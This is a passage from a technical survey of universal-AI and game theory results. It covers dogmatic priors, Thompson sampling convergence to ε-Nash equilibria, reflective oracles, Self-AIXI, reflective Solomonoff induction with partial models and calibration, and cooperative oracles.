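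Leike shows how to build such a prior around any computable deterministic strategy π. The construction starts with any mixture of environments and adds a copy of each environment that behaves identically while the player follows π but gives no reward from the first deviation onward. The copies get a total weight of 1 − ε and the original mixture gets ε. While the player follows π, each copy produces the same observations as its original, so their relative weights never change. A deviation can earn rewards only in the original mixture, so it is worth at most ε. The player therefore follows π as long as π seems to be worth more than ε. Leike calls this a dogmatic prior.

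Two players with dogmatic priors can get stuck with suboptimal policies in matching pennies if neither knows the rules. Let the winner of each round get 1 and the loser 0. The matcher is dogmatic about repeating heads, heads, tails, and the opponent about always showing heads, so the matcher wins two thirds of the rounds and the opponent one third. With ε = 0.01, neither ever deviates, although either player could win every round if only that player changed. The matcher would need to always show heads, and the opponent would need to repeat tails, tails, heads.

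Knowing the rules would remove this fear, because a player who flips a fair coin wins half the rounds on average against any opponent, so no deviation can lead to permanent losses. In the prisoner's dilemma, Ann's fear can last even though she knows the game. We can find an equilibrium in which Bob would do what she fears because the game allows him to do it, whereas no equilibrium can include a trap that isn't in the game.

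Dogmatic priors are deliberately bad, but Leike also reports a theorem by Laurent Orseau that covers every prior. If the class contains all computable environments, a Bayesian player eventually stays 1/2 below the best possible value in at least one of them. The proof uses an environment in which one action always gives a reward of 1/2, while the other starts a stretch without reward that is longer the later it begins. A Bayesian player can't keep trying the second action for ever, because each attempt would lose nearly all the value available at the time, and the player would come to predict this. At some point it therefore stops trying. In another environment, which is identical up to that point, the second action later becomes the better one, but the player doesn't discover this because it no longer tries that action.

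### Thompson sampling

In 1933 William Thompson proposed a way to choose among options with unknown payoffs. The version for general environments repeats three steps.

1. Draw one environment at random, according to current beliefs.
2. Act optimally for that environment for a block of H rounds.
3. Update beliefs on everything observed during the block.

For a block that starts in round t, the horizon rule sets H to the smallest k for which the rounds from t + k onwards carry at most a fraction εₜ of the discount weight that remains at t. The tolerances εₜ are positive and shrink to zero. With a discount factor of 0.9, a block lasts 22 rounds for a tolerance of 0.1, 44 for 0.01 and 66 for 0.001. Long blocks are useful because some actions bring rewards only after a long series of losses, and a player who drew a new environment every round might give up halfway each time.

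In the trap example, a Thompson player who hasn't yet tried right goes right in each block with probability 0.4. The chance of not having tried it after ten blocks is 0.6¹⁰, about 0.6%. After trying right, the player earns 1 per round if right is safe and nothing if it is a trap. Averaged over the player's initial beliefs, this comes to 0.4 per round in the long run, less than the 0.5 that the Bayesian player earns by always going left. However, Thompson sampling does find the better action if right is safe.

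Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, proved that the method is asymptotically optimal in mean for any countable class of environments. This means that in every environment of the class,

E[V\*(hₜ) − V(hₜ)] → 0 as t → ∞,

where hₜ is the history before round t, V\* is the best value available from there, and V is the value of continuing with Thompson sampling. Both values start from the player's current position. A player already in the trap therefore counts as optimal, since every continuation is worth 0.

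Leike explains the idea by sorting the environments the player might draw into three groups. In the first, the optimal strategies also do well in the true environment. In the second, the expected rewards are too high, and the player learns this when the actual rewards are lower. In the third, the expected rewards are too low, and acting on these environments may teach the player nothing. But the true environment keeps a positive weight, so the player keeps drawing from the first group and then gets higher rewards than those expected under the third.

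This argument works best when nothing is random, because otherwise bad luck can look like evidence. The general proof compares forecasts instead. Suppose the true environment μ and the drawn environment ρ agree to within η about the value of each other's optimal strategies. Then

value in μ of ρ's best strategy
≥ value in ρ of ρ's best strategy − η
≥ value in ρ of μ's best strategy − η
≥ value in μ of μ's best strategy − 2η.

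So the player loses at most 2η by acting on ρ. The proof shows that such agreement becomes likely for any small η. The forecasts of the environments that keep weight converge on the actual play. The player also keeps a positive chance of following either strategy, so a lasting disagreement about one of them would show up in those forecasts.

### From one player to many

For this to apply to games, Thompson sampling must itself belong to the class of strategies, since each player's environment may contain other Thompson players. A strategy in the class computes action probabilities from the history alone, which doesn't record which environment the player drew. Wyeth and colleagues therefore use the player's actions since the block began to infer how likely each environment is to have been drawn. They weight each environment by its probability at the start of the block, multiplied by the probability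 that its optimal strategy would have taken those actions. For example, if two environments start with equal weight, and the optimal strategy is always to go left in one and always to go right in the other, then after one move left the player goes left for the rest of the block. A machine with the oracle can do this calculation.

Each player's true environment is then in the class that player samples from, so each player is asymptotically optimal in mean. A small expected shortfall from the optimal value makes a large shortfall unlikely. For example, if the expected shortfall is 0.001, the probability that it is 0.05 or more is at most 2%. So for every ε > 0, the probability that a given player's strategy is an ε-best response tends to 1. Because there are finitely many players, the probability that they are in an ε-Nash equilibrium also tends to 1.

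The players may have different discount functions and change environments at different times. They do not need to know how many opponents they have. With the limit-computable oracle, the same limit-computable strategies work for every computable game.

Unlike Ann, a Thompson player eventually tests what happens after a deviation, so the theorem concerns real best responses. But the theorem still allows the player to lapse occasionally, forever. In Leike's example, a better path might open at any time, so the player has to keep checking for it. With a discount factor of 0.9, each check leaves the player at least 0.045 below the best available value. The checks become rarer, but with probability one there are infinitely many of them.

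### What this means in matching pennies

Suppose two Thompson players with the same discount factor play matching pennies without knowing the rules or that an opponent exists. The winner of each round gets 1 and the loser gets 0, so either player could secure an average of 1/2 by flipping a fair coin. Once both play ε-best responses, each expects an average payoff of at least 1/2 − ε. Their expected averages sum to 1, so each also expects at most 1/2 + ε, and neither could get more than 1/2 + 2ε even by responding perfectly to the other. If the players care only about the current round and ε is 0.01, each must show heads with a probability between 0.48 and 0.52. For patient players, the bound limits how predictable they are on average over the coming rounds.

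The theorem gives no time by which this happens. A hypothesis with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, typical for one whose shortest description takes 100 bits, would take about 10³⁰ draws to come up once, unless the evidence raised its weight first. Reinforcement learning researchers often look for bounds on learning time that grow only polynomially as the required accuracy and certainty increase, but Leike notes that no such bound is possible for environments this general.

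The theorem also doesn't limit losses along the way, so the matcher could lose each of the first million rounds without contradicting it. A further theorem in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike's thesis, does limit total losses, but only if players can recover from mistakes. The loss from playing badly until round t, and optimally from then on, must shrink to zero as t grows. The theorem also requires a discount function that decreases steadily and a planning horizon that grows more slowly than t. Under these conditions, the average loss per round, compared with the best strategy for someone who knew the environment, tends to zero. The recovery condition is demanding with a constant discount factor, because the player's horizon never grows and recovery has to become ever faster. An opponent who never forgives can also make the condition fail.

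The theorem also doesn't determine which equilibrium the players approach. This makes no difference in a zero-sum game such as matching pennies, because each player gets the same value in every equilibrium. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma it does matter, because permanent defection is an equilibrium and, with patient players, so is cooperation backed by the threat of punishment. Leike points out that the theorem doesn't imply that Thompson players will learn to cooperate. The outcome depends on their priors and on chance.

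### Priors that do not sum to one

Leike and colleagues allowed the simplicity weights 2 to the power −K, which sum to less than one, and said in a footnote that the missing weight "turns out to be unimportant". It is unimportant for a Bayesian player, who needs only a forecast, because the oracle can complete a mixture whose weights fall short of one. But a Thompson player has to draw a particular environment. If the weights sum to 0.8, the first draw selects no environment a fifth of the time, and the algorithm doesn't specify what to do in that case.

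Wyeth and colleagues considered several repairs. Dividing every weight by the total has the problem with ratios described in the previous section. Completing the mixture gives a forecast but no weights for the separate environments. The oracle could complete each weight individually, but nobody has shown that the completed weights would sum to one.

Their theorem therefore assumes a prior that is estimable and sums to one. Such priors are easy to find, for example by giving the kth machine on the list a weight of 2⁻ᵏ. So strategies that converge still exist, but the theorem doesn't cover the simplicity prior that Solomonoff induction and AIXI normally use.

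### Stronger equilibria and gentler exploration

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in the mathematical theory of agents, responded to the 2016 result by arguing that it should extend to subgame perfect equilibria and even to proper ones. A proper equilibrium is one that remains stable if players occasionally make mistakes, with mistakes that lose more payoff being much less likely than those that lose less. Kosoy also expected that, under some assumptions, players could explore less drastically than Thompson samplers, who may sacrifice many whole horizons before they converge.

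Leike and colleagues were less hopeful about subgame perfection. They wrote that players who don't know the environment must settle for a weaker equilibrium, because they can't learn about parts of it that they never visit. If a player's first move is a choice between two doors with a different game behind each, a player who stays in one game forever may learn nothing about the other. Subgame perfection may be more attainable in a repeated game, because players who occasionally slip can see how the others react. A theorem for such games would have to specify how often players slip and after which histories their strategies must be optimal.

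Gentler exploration also needs assumptions. In the trap example, even a cautious player can find out whether right is safe only by trying it. A rule that explores less could work if players knew that mistakes were recoverable, or knew enough about the game to rule out traps. Wyeth and colleagues left the conclusion of the 2016 convergence theorem unchanged, and no proof of either extension seems to have appeared since.

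## Predicting oneself and partly known data, 2015–2026

The players in the last two sections use a mixture to form beliefs about one another. A single reasoner can use the same kind of mixture to form beliefs about its own future behaviour and to learn a rule that covers only part of its data.

### A predictor that belongs to its own class

In a 2015 paper, Fallenstein and colleagues described reflective Solomonoff induction, a mixture over everything that machines with a reflective oracle can generate, with more weight on simpler machines. As with the mixture of strategies ζ, the oracle's completion makes the predictor a member of the class it dominates. Some of the predictor's hypotheses can react to its forecasts, unlike those of ordinary Solomonoff induction.

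Let B be a machine that asks the oracle in each round whether the predictor gives the digit 1 a probability above one half. B prints 0 if the answer is 1, and 1 if the answer is 0. Its output resembles the sequence z from the background section, which defeats any forecaster. But B is one of the predictor's hypotheses, so by the merging theorem the forecasts approach B's true probabilities with probability one. Whenever the forecast differs from one half, B is certain to print the digit with the lower forecast probability, so the forecast is wrong by more than one half. This can happen only finitely often, so from some round on the forecast is exactly one half, and B's own probabilities approach one half too.

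The same paper extended this idea to an agent, reflective AIXI, which Wyeth and Hutter consider an underrated model of an agent that is part of its world. With a suitable oracle, reflective AIXI is limit-computable, which nobody has shown for exact AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter see its unlimited computing power as its main weakness, because this makes it unclear what the model implies about self-improving agents.

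### Planning one step ahead

Reflective AIXI is uncertain about its environment but knows its own strategy. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), by Elliot Catt and colleagues, introduced Self-AIXI, an agent that is uncertain about both. In reinforcement learning, a program may choose actions by searching through many possible futures and then train a model to imitate those choices. Self-AIXI, which was inspired by this method, uses the model in place of the search.

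The agent has a mixture ξ over environments, which it updates on what it observes, and a mixture ζ over strategies, which it updates on its own actions. In each round it does the following:

1. For each available action, it estimates the total discounted reward it would get by taking that action now and then behaving as ζ predicts in the environment ξ.
2. It takes the action with the highest estimate.

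So the agent optimises only its current action and predicts its later ones. If ζ were right about what the agent would do after every possible history, no change to a single action would increase the expected reward. With discounting, it follows that no change to the whole strategy would either.

Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI's performance converges to that of the optimal agent under two assumptions, one of which is that Self-AIXI's own strategy belongs to the class that ζ covers. Satisfying this assumption is a one-player grain-of-truth problem, because the strategy depends on ζ, which depends on the class. The paper gave no example of such a class.

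In 2025, Wyeth and colleagues supplied a suitable class, made up of the strategies that machines with a reflective oracle can carry out. When ζ is the dominant mixture over this class, Self-AIXI belongs to the class for the same reason that best responses do. Their first theorem requires environments whose probabilities a program can estimate without the oracle, and no program can list all such environments. Their second theorem avoids this problem by letting the environments use the same oracle as the strategies.

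### Sink or swim

Catt and colleagues call the second assumption "reasonable off-policy". The agent's shortfall is the value of the best strategy minus the value of behaving as ζ predicts. In Meulemans and colleagues' version of the condition, the next-round shortfall after the worst possible current action, averaged over histories, must be at most 1 + α times the average next-round shortfall after an action drawn from the self-model. The constant α is positive and below 1/γ − 1, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, the first shortfall can be at most about 11% larger than the second.

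Under this condition, the shortfall converges to zero. Once the self-model predicts actual play well, the current shortfall is at most γ times the largest shortfall that any current action could lead to. By the condition, it is also at most γ(1 + α) < 1 times the shortfall expected next round. Repeating the argument over k rounds multiplies the bound by this factor k times, so a large enough k brings it as close to zero as we like.

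Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, objects that the condition "essentially assumes the conclusion" and gives an example in which it fails. An agent on an island wants to reach a better one. It swims well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink.

We measure value as the discounted average reward per round, with γ = 0.9. Staying gives 0.5 every round. Jumping gives 0 in that round, followed by 1 per round forever if the agent then swims, or 0 forever if it sinks. The agent knows all this, but its self-model gives only probability 0.4 to swimming after a jump. Jumping therefore seems to be worth 0.9 · 0.4 = 0.36, so the agent stays. It never finds out that its own decision rule would choose to swim once it was in the water. An agent that planned two steps ahead would jump, which is worth 0.9.

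The shortfall is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 after a jump and 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 after staying, so the first is 50% larger and the condition fails. If s is the self-model's probability of swimming, the agent stays whenever s is below 5/9, and the condition fails for exactly the same values. So in this example, assuming the condition amounts to assuming that the agent doesn't get stuck, which supports Wyeth's objection.

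In 2025 Wyeth and colleagues noted that nobody had shown the condition to hold for any combination of strategies and environments. Catt and colleagues had conjectured that it holds for all reasonable classes, with some exotic exceptions. Meulemans and colleagues disproved this conjecture in 2025, using a prior like the dogmatic ones in the previous section. They showed that an agent with a simplicity prior can fail to converge in a computable environment, even though its beliefs contain a grain of truth. The result holds for every fixed number of planning steps and with any oracle or none. It relies on a particular choice of the programming language that defines simplicity, so it doesn't show that the agent fails in every language.

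### Two ways around the condition

One solution is for the agent to plan further ahead as time passes. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if the number of steps it plans ahead grows without limit and the errors in its calculations shrink to zero, its strategy becomes nearly optimal relative to its own beliefs.

The other approach is to explore. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) has Self-AIXI choose an action completely at random with a small probability τ in each round. Any short sequence of actions then always has at least some minimum probability. If the agent's forecasts of what follows such a sequence stayed wrong, its forecasts of actual play would stay wrong too, which the merging theorem rules out. The agent therefore learns the value of actions it would otherwise avoid.

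Even without the off-policy condition, the agent's value eventually stays within a fixed distance of the best possible value, with probability one. From the terms in Kim and Lee's proof, this distance is 2τ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, an agent that explores in one round out of a thousand ends up at most 0.02 below the best value.

Exploration can also be fatal. If sinking were an option for the swimmer in every round, an agent that explored at a fixed rate would eventually drown with probability one. As with Thompson sampling, the agent would still be optimal according to the theorem.

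Kim and Lee's main subject is another agent, AIQI, which has no model of its environment. For each action, it predicts the total reward over the next H rounds, given its own way of choosing, and it takes the action with the highest prediction, apart from occasional exploration. It learns each total only after H rounds, so it rotates among N predictors, with N at least H, so that each predictor's last total is known before its next turn. AIQI also needs a grain of truth, because the totals depend on its own future behaviour, and a reflective oracle again provides one. If several such agents play a game, with probability one they eventually stay in an ε-Nash equilibrium. Thompson samplers have a weaker guarantee, because they may keep leaving equilibrium, though less and less often.

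### One belief about actions and observations

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world. Wyeth's agent instead applies reflective Solomonoff induction to the whole history, including its own actions. It takes the action with the highest expected reward conditional on taking that action. This is a form of evidential decision theory, in which an action can be good because of what it indicates as well as what it causes.

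Wyeth's agent also plans only one step ahead, because planning further would assume that it will control its later actions. Samuel Alexander suggested the example of a robot cleaning up a nuclear site, where radiation in some rooms can flip bits in its memory and make it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, because it plans its actions and never learns to predict that they will go wrong. An agent that predicts its own actions can learn which rooms to avoid. This benefit comes from the agent's uncertainty about its own later actions, which is also what keeps the swimmer on the island.

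With a reflective oracle, the probabilities that separate and joint beliefs assign to any history differ by at most a constant factor. An agent that starts with separate beliefs can therefore still learn that its actions and its surroundings are connected. To prove the bound, note that some machine generates actions from ζ and observations from the separate environment mixture, so the joint mixture dominates this combination. Conversely, ζ dominates the joint mixture's forecasts of actions, and the environment mixture dominates the joint mixture's forecasts of observations. Multiplying these two bounds shows that the combination dominates the joint mixture.

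Wyeth also proposed a theorem that an agent is nearly optimal if it is confident enough that it will keep following its own rule, but later marked the proof as broken.

### An oracle for the predictor's own forecasts

Meulemans and colleagues also use joint beliefs. Their hypotheses are "universes", programs that generate the agent's actions and observations together. If a program stops producing output, the missing probability counts as the probability that the universe ends, along with the agent.

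In such a universe, an agent's own choice can be evidence about other agents. Suppose an agent in a prisoner's dilemma gives probability 0.4 to both players cooperating, 0.4 to both defecting, and 0.1 to each of the other two outcomes. The other player then cooperates with probability 0.8 if the agent cooperates and 0.2 if the agent defects. With the payoffs used in earlier sections (2 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, 4 for a lone defector and −1 for the other player), cooperating is worth 0.8 · 2 − 0.2 = 1.4 and defecting is worth 0.2 · 4 = 0.8. The agent therefore cooperates, although defecting would give a higher payoff against any fixed action of the other player. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a simplicity prior always contains such correlations, because one program describing two similar agents can be shorter than two separate programs.

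They give two ways to ensure a grain of truth. One uses reflective oracles and leads to agents much like Wyeth's. The other is a new construction, the reflective universal inductor (RUI). Given a history h, a digit b and a threshold p, its oracle returns whether ρ(b|h) > p, where ρ is a simplicity-weighted mixture over machines that can consult this same oracle. The oracle may answer at random only if ρ(b|h) = p.

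For example, ρ could be a mixture of three machines. The first has weight 1/2, queries the oracle on whether ρ gives the digit 1 a probability above 1/2, and prints the opposite of the answer. The second has weight 1/8 and always prints 1. The third has weight 3/8 and never prints anything. If the oracle answers 1 with probability r, then ρ gives the digit 1 a probability of (1 − r)/2 + 1/8. If this were above 1/2, r would have to be 1 and the probability would be 1/8. If it were below 1/2, r would have to be 0 and the probability would be 5/8. Both cases are contradictory, so the probability is 1/2 and r is 1/4. The digit 0 gets 1/8, and the third machine's 3/8 goes to neither digit. A reflective oracle would have to divide that 3/8 between the two digits, in proportions unrelated to simplicity.

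| | Reflective oracle | RUI oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Queries are about | The output of any machine | The forecasts of one mixture |
| Lost probability | Divided among the possible outputs | Left out of the mixture |
| Priors | Agents can have different ones | All agents share one |
| Queries per digit printed | No limit | A limit that the machine sets in advance |
| Planning | Exact, with no horizon | Approximate, with a finite horizon |

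Queries are limited so that the existence proof works. Within this limit, a machine can still find any forecast to a chosen accuracy by repeated halving, and ten queries give an accuracy of about a thousandth. But exact planning can require infinitely many queries, so these agents approximate and rely on the growing horizons described above. The RUI is closer to Solomonoff's original idea, while reflective oracles suit agents that start with different beliefs or need exact best responses.

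### Rules that cover only part of the data

In all the results so far, the learner's hypotheses include the process that generates the data. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* drops this requirement. Kusum asks whether the reflective predictor can learn a rule about some of the digits when the rest may come from any source, including an adversary.

One such rule, from the background section, is that every second digit copies the one before it. Solomonoff induction without normalisation can fail on sequences that follow this rule.

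Kusum's proof that the reflective predictor succeeds compares it with a specially built hypothesis. At the copied digits, the hypothesis predicts the copy with certainty. Everywhere else, it repeats the predictor's own forecast. A machine with the oracle can calculate those forecasts, so the hypothesis is in the class and the predictor dominates it. On any sequence that obeys the rule, the two give the same probability to every free digit, so those factors cancel when we divide one by the other. Only the copied digits are left, and dominance gives

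Σ log₂(1/forecast for the correct copy) ≤ K + C.

K is the length in bits of the shortest program that states the rule, and C is a constant that depends on the predictor and the programming language but not on the rule.

If K + C is 1,000, for example, each copied digit to which the predictor gives a probability below 0.9 uses up at least 0.152 of the 1,000 bits. The infinite sequence can therefore contain at most 6,578 such digits, no matter who chooses the free digits. The argument doesn't work for ordinary Solomonoff induction because its next-digit forecasts are only limit-computable, so a hypothesis that repeats them need not be in its class.

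### Rules that give a range

Kusum's main theorem covers rules that only limit a probability. An example is "after two wet days, the chance of rain is between 60% and 80%". Such a rule consists of a computable lower bound l(h) and upper bound u(h) on the probability that the next digit is 1, for every history h. Where the rule doesn't apply, the bounds are 0 and 1. Let dₜ be the distance from the predictor's forecast in round t to the allowed interval, or zero if the forecast is inside it. Then for every process that obeys the bounds, computable or not,

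2 · E[Σ dₜ²] ≤ (K + C) ln 2,

where K is now the length of the shortest program that computes both bounds. The sum is finite with probability one, so dₜ tends to zero.

This time the comparison hypothesis moves each forecast to the nearest point of the allowed interval. Suppose the interval runs from 0.6 to 0.8 and the predictor forecasts 0.4, so the hypothesis forecasts 0.6. If the true probability is 0.7, the hypothesis gains on average

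0.7 ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.3 ln(0.4/0.6) ≈ 0.162

in log-probability over the predictor in that round. The smallest possible gain is 0.081, when the true probability is 0.6, because any other allowed value is further from the predictor's forecast. By a standard result called Pinsker's inequality, this minimum is always at least 2dₜ², which here is 2 · 0.2² = 0.08. Dominance limits the total gain over all rounds to (K + C) ln 2, and the theorem follows.

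The theorem also limits how often the forecast can be outside the interval by more than some margin ε. Each time this happens, it adds more than ε² to the sum, so the expected number of violations is at most

(K + C) ln 2 / (2ε²).

With K + C = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, this is 693.1/0.02, or about 34,700 violations over the whole infinite sequence. With ε = 0.01 it is about 3.5 million. A thousand bits is only 125 characters of program text, and C has no known value, so these figures are only illustrative. The theorem also doesn't limit how late the violations can happen.

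If the two bounds are equal, the rule fixes an exact probability. For example, an adversary might choose every odd digit while each even digit copies the one before it with probability 0.9. The predictor's forecast probability of a copy then converges to 0.9 with probability one. The corresponding question about random rules is still open for ordinary Solomonoff induction.

Kusum extends the theorem to events over the next m digits, such as "at least three of the next seven days are wet". The proof divides the rounds into m groups so that the m-digit stretches within each group don't overlap. Adding up the groups' bounds makes the total about m times as large. For seven days, with the same K + C and ε, the bound is about 243,000 violations.

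Kosoy had earlier constructed a forecaster for a broader kind of incomplete model. Kusum's rules are more restricted, but the theorem applies to the reflective Solomonoff predictor itself and gives an explicit error bound.

### Calibration on every sequence

A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on about 70% of the days to which it gives a 70% chance of rain. A Bayesian expects to be calibrated, but this expectation relies on their own beliefs. Kusum proves that a version of calibration holds for the reflective predictor on every sequence, with no assumption about where the data come from.

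For a range of forecasts, such as 0.6 to 0.7, each round gets a weight that depends on its forecast. The weight is 1 in most of the range, falls smoothly to 0 at its ends and is 0 outside it. If the total weight grows without limit, the weighted average of outcomes minus forecasts tends to zero. The weighted frequency of 1s in these rounds therefore ends up within the range, or arbitrarily close to it.

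The proof uses another comparison hypothesis, which corrects a suspected bias. Suppose the predictor repeatedly gives a digit a 0.6 probability of being 1, but the digit is 1 in 70% of those rounds. A hypothesis that raises these forecasts to 0.648 and leaves the others unchanged gains an average of 0.0155 nats of log-probability in each of those rounds. If dominance limits the total gain to 1,000 bits (693 nats), the predictor can make this mistake for only about 45,000 rounds.

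The weights have to change smoothly because a machine can't tell whether a forecast is exactly at the end of a range. If the weights changed abruptly, the statement could also be false. For example, in the sequence z built against this predictor, the digit is 1 after every forecast below one half. Kusum's theorem still applies to z and implies that the forecasts converge to one half. The predictor can make only finitely many forecasts at any fixed distance from one half, because those forecasts would always be wrong in the same direction.

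### Recovering every hypothesis from one predictor

These proofs rely on the fact that any hypothesis a program can compute from the predictor's forecasts is in the class. Kusum also asks the converse question, whether a program can compute every hypothesis in the class from one predictor's forecasts. Dominance alone doesn't guarantee this. For any predictor that gives every finite string a positive probability, Kusum constructs a second predictor whose probabilities are always within a factor of two of the first one's, but which no program can compute from the first.

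However, we can choose a dominant predictor for which the converse does hold. The new predictor agrees with the old one except after the histories 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on, where its forecasts store the hypotheses. These forecasts hardly matter, because each history puts the first 0 in a different position, so any sequence passes through at most one of them. We list every probability that any hypothesis gives to a next digit of 1, and assign one number p from this list to each of these histories. After that history, the new predictor gives the digit 1 a probability of (1 + p)/3.

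A program recovers p by multiplying the forecast by 3 and subtracting 1, so a forecast of 0.6 stands for p = 0.8. The altered forecasts are all between 1/3 and 2/3, and at most one of them affects any given sequence. The new predictor therefore gives every string at least a third of the probability the old one did, so it still dominates the whole class.

Like the RUI's mixture, this predictor gives access to a whole class of hypotheses through its forecasts alone. But the access is artificial, since a program has to read forecasts mostly for histories that never happen. Kusum leaves open whether the standard reflective predictor already has this property.

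## Modelling choices the results depend on

Kusum's theorems concern a single predictor, so they don't depend on whether anyone else has a reflective oracle. The theorems about games need further assumptions, several of which researchers dispute. Replacing a disputed assumption can make a theorem false, or leave it true but about players unlike the ones we care about.

### One oracle for all players

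In the theorems about several players, all of them consult the same oracle. This matters in the earlier game, where two people get 1 each if they choose the same meeting place and 0 otherwise. Suppose Ann's oracle makes both players go to the station, and Bob's makes both go to the park. Both oracles are reflective, so each is right about every machine that consults it. But Bob's program doesn't consult Ann's oracle, so when Ann asks about his program, she learns only what it would do if it did. She goes to the station, certain that Bob will be there, but he goes to the park.

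The 2015 theorem that agents with reflective oracles play a Nash equilibrium is false when the players' oracles are unrelated. It still holds in games with a single equilibrium, such as matching pennies, because every reflective oracle gives the players the same probabilities in those games.

Learning doesn't fix this failure. Ann's beliefs cover the strategies that machines can run with her oracle. An oracle can assign any completion to a machine that never prints anything, so Bob's could supply a strategy for matching pennies that always shows the side Ann considers less likely. Her forecasts would be wrong by at least one half in every round, so the merging theorem can't apply. Bob would stand above Ann in the kind of hierarchy that reflective oracles were meant to avoid.

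The players don't have to share one oracle. We could label each query with the oracle it is addressed to, and the 2015 existence proof would then give a pair of oracles, each right about machines that consult either. With such a pair, the answers Ann gets from her oracle describe what Bob actually does, and the equilibrium theorem holds again. But we would still have to explain how separate reasoners would come to have such a pair.

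Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify assuming that people share an oracle. They see a good case for the assumption when an agent predicts itself, since the agent can sensibly use one oracle for its beliefs about both itself and its surroundings. The surroundings needn't contain an oracle, as long as they belong to the class of environments the agent considers. Wyeth and colleagues also suggest, more speculatively, that members of a common culture, or the parts of a single mind, might share something like an oracle.

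Kosoy objected to the 2016 paper that real agents would have to replace the oracle with a computable substitute. There would probably be many substitutes, and nothing guarantees good results when agents using different substitutes interact. One remedy would be a natural family of oracles such that any agent computable with one member is at least approximately computable with every other. Kosoy thought this possible but not straightforward.

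### Which equilibrium the players get

Even a shared oracle does not determine which equilibrium the players reach. In the stag hunt, two hunters each choose between a stag and a hare. A hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does. A stag is worth 4 to each if both hunt it, but a hunter who hunts it alone gets nothing.

If the other hunter chooses the stag with probability q, the stag is worth 4q on average. Dividing all payoffs by 4 to get utilities between 0 and 1, the hunter's comparison machine outputs 1, for the stag, with probability

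(q − 3/4 + 1)/2 = (4q + 1)/8.

If both hunters always choose the stag, the machine's probability is 5/8, so the oracle must answer 1, as assumed. If both always choose the hare, the probability is 1/8, so the oracle must answer 0, which is also consistent. The only other equilibrium has both choosing the stag with probability 3/4, which makes the machine's probability exactly 1/2. By Fallenstein and colleagues' theorem, each of these equilibria is produced by some reflective oracle. The hunters run the same programs in every case, but they get 4 each with the first oracle and 3 each with the others.

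The equilibrium theorem holds for any choice of oracle, but whether such hunters catch the stag depends on which oracle is chosen. Kosoy considered this a serious gap, because the oracle determines in advance how every possible game is played, whereas a realistic account would probably include some kind of negotiation.

One response is to choose the oracle by the outcome it leads to. *Cooperative oracles introduction*, joint work with Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon, proposes looking for a Pareto optimum among reflective oracles. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no alternative would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. In the stag hunt, this picks the oracle under which both hunters hunt the stag.

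The condition rules out no oracles, however, if it is applied to all machines at once. For every machine with a utility function there is another with the opposite one, so any change of oracle makes some machine worse off. For cooperative oracles, the condition therefore covers only the machines that a computation refers to, directly or through other machines. A spectator who wants the hunters to fail doesn't affect the choice of oracle, because neither hunter's program refers to the spectator.

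The introduction calls this notion of dependence "clunky", and a small change to the game shows why. Suppose a jailer wants two prisoners to do badly exactly as much as they want to do well. If the jailer only watches, the jailer's preferences don't count towards Pareto optimality. But if the jailer must give one of the prisoners an extra ten-billionth of a unit of utility, the prisoners' payoffs depend on someone whose interests are exactly opposed to theirs, so every outcome is Pareto optimal again.

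Cooperative oracles also choose only among answers that are already consistent. They can't make best-responding players cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where the only consistent answer is defection. If each player instead cooperates with exactly the probability that the other does, any shared probability is consistent, and a cooperative oracle picks 1. When players choose between two equally good meeting places, both equilibria are Pareto optimal, so the oracle's choice is still arbitrary. *Distributed Cooperation* reports a procedure for finding a Pareto-optimal equilibrium, extended from two players with two moves each to any number of players and moves.

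*Reflective oracles and superationality* instead changes the players. Each player uses the oracle to estimate the probabilities of both players' actions. If a small joint shift towards some pair of actions would benefit both players, each makes its half of the shift. The oracle's answers can be right only where no such shift remains, so in the prisoner's dilemma the players reach a Pareto-optimal outcome, to within the accuracy of their estimates.

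This makes the player cooperate even with an opponent who always defects, because any move towards defection would hurt the opponent. A fallback rule that guarantees the player a minimum payoff fixes this problem, but two players who both demand too much will then defect against each other.

In the stag hunt, the players can get stuck hunting hares. If both moved to a 10% chance of choosing the stag, each would expect 4 · 0.01 + 3 · 0.9 = 2.74 instead of 3. Further joint increases raise their expected payoff only once the probability exceeds 3/8. A player willing to go up to 3/4 alone can draw the other towards the stag, but expects only 3/4 instead of 3 against someone who always hunts hares.

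### Causal and evidential reasoning

The agents in the 2015 theorem are causal reasoners, so they compare their own actions while holding the other players' programs fixed. Suppose two copies of such an agent play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used in earlier sections (2 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, 4 for defecting alone and −1 for cooperating alone). If the other copy cooperates with probability c, cooperating is worth 2c − (1 − c) = 3c − 1 and defecting is worth 4c. Defecting is better by 1 + c, which is always positive, so both copies defect and get 0 with every reflective oracle.

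An evidential reasoner, like those in the previous section, treats its own action as evidence about what the copy will do. Let m be the probability, given either action, that the copy does the same. Cooperating is then worth 2m − (1 − m) = 3m − 1, and defecting is worth 4(1 − m). Cooperating is better if m is above 5/7, or about 71%. A reasoner certain that the copy will match it expects 2 from cooperating and 0 from defecting.

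The argument for causal reasoning is that choosing an action doesn't change what the copy does, and defection has the higher payoff whatever the copy does. Meulemans and colleagues reply that similarities between agents are facts about the world, which a good forecaster should use. For example, several AI systems may be instances of one model, and systems built separately may arrive at the same solution to a task. They also cite thought experiments by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, in some of which causal reasoners make choices that are inconsistent over time.

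Fallenstein and colleagues compare the reflective condition to a test for causal reasoners that James Joyce and Allan Gibbard describe. An action passes if it is still best after the player accounts for the evidence that it chose that action. In matching pennies against an accurate predictor, choosing heads fails because it is evidence that the opponent has prepared for heads, whereas flipping a fair coin passes. The test doesn't lead the copies to cooperate, because a player who learns that it will cooperate infers that its copy will too, and defecting against a cooperator gives a payoff of 4 instead of 2.

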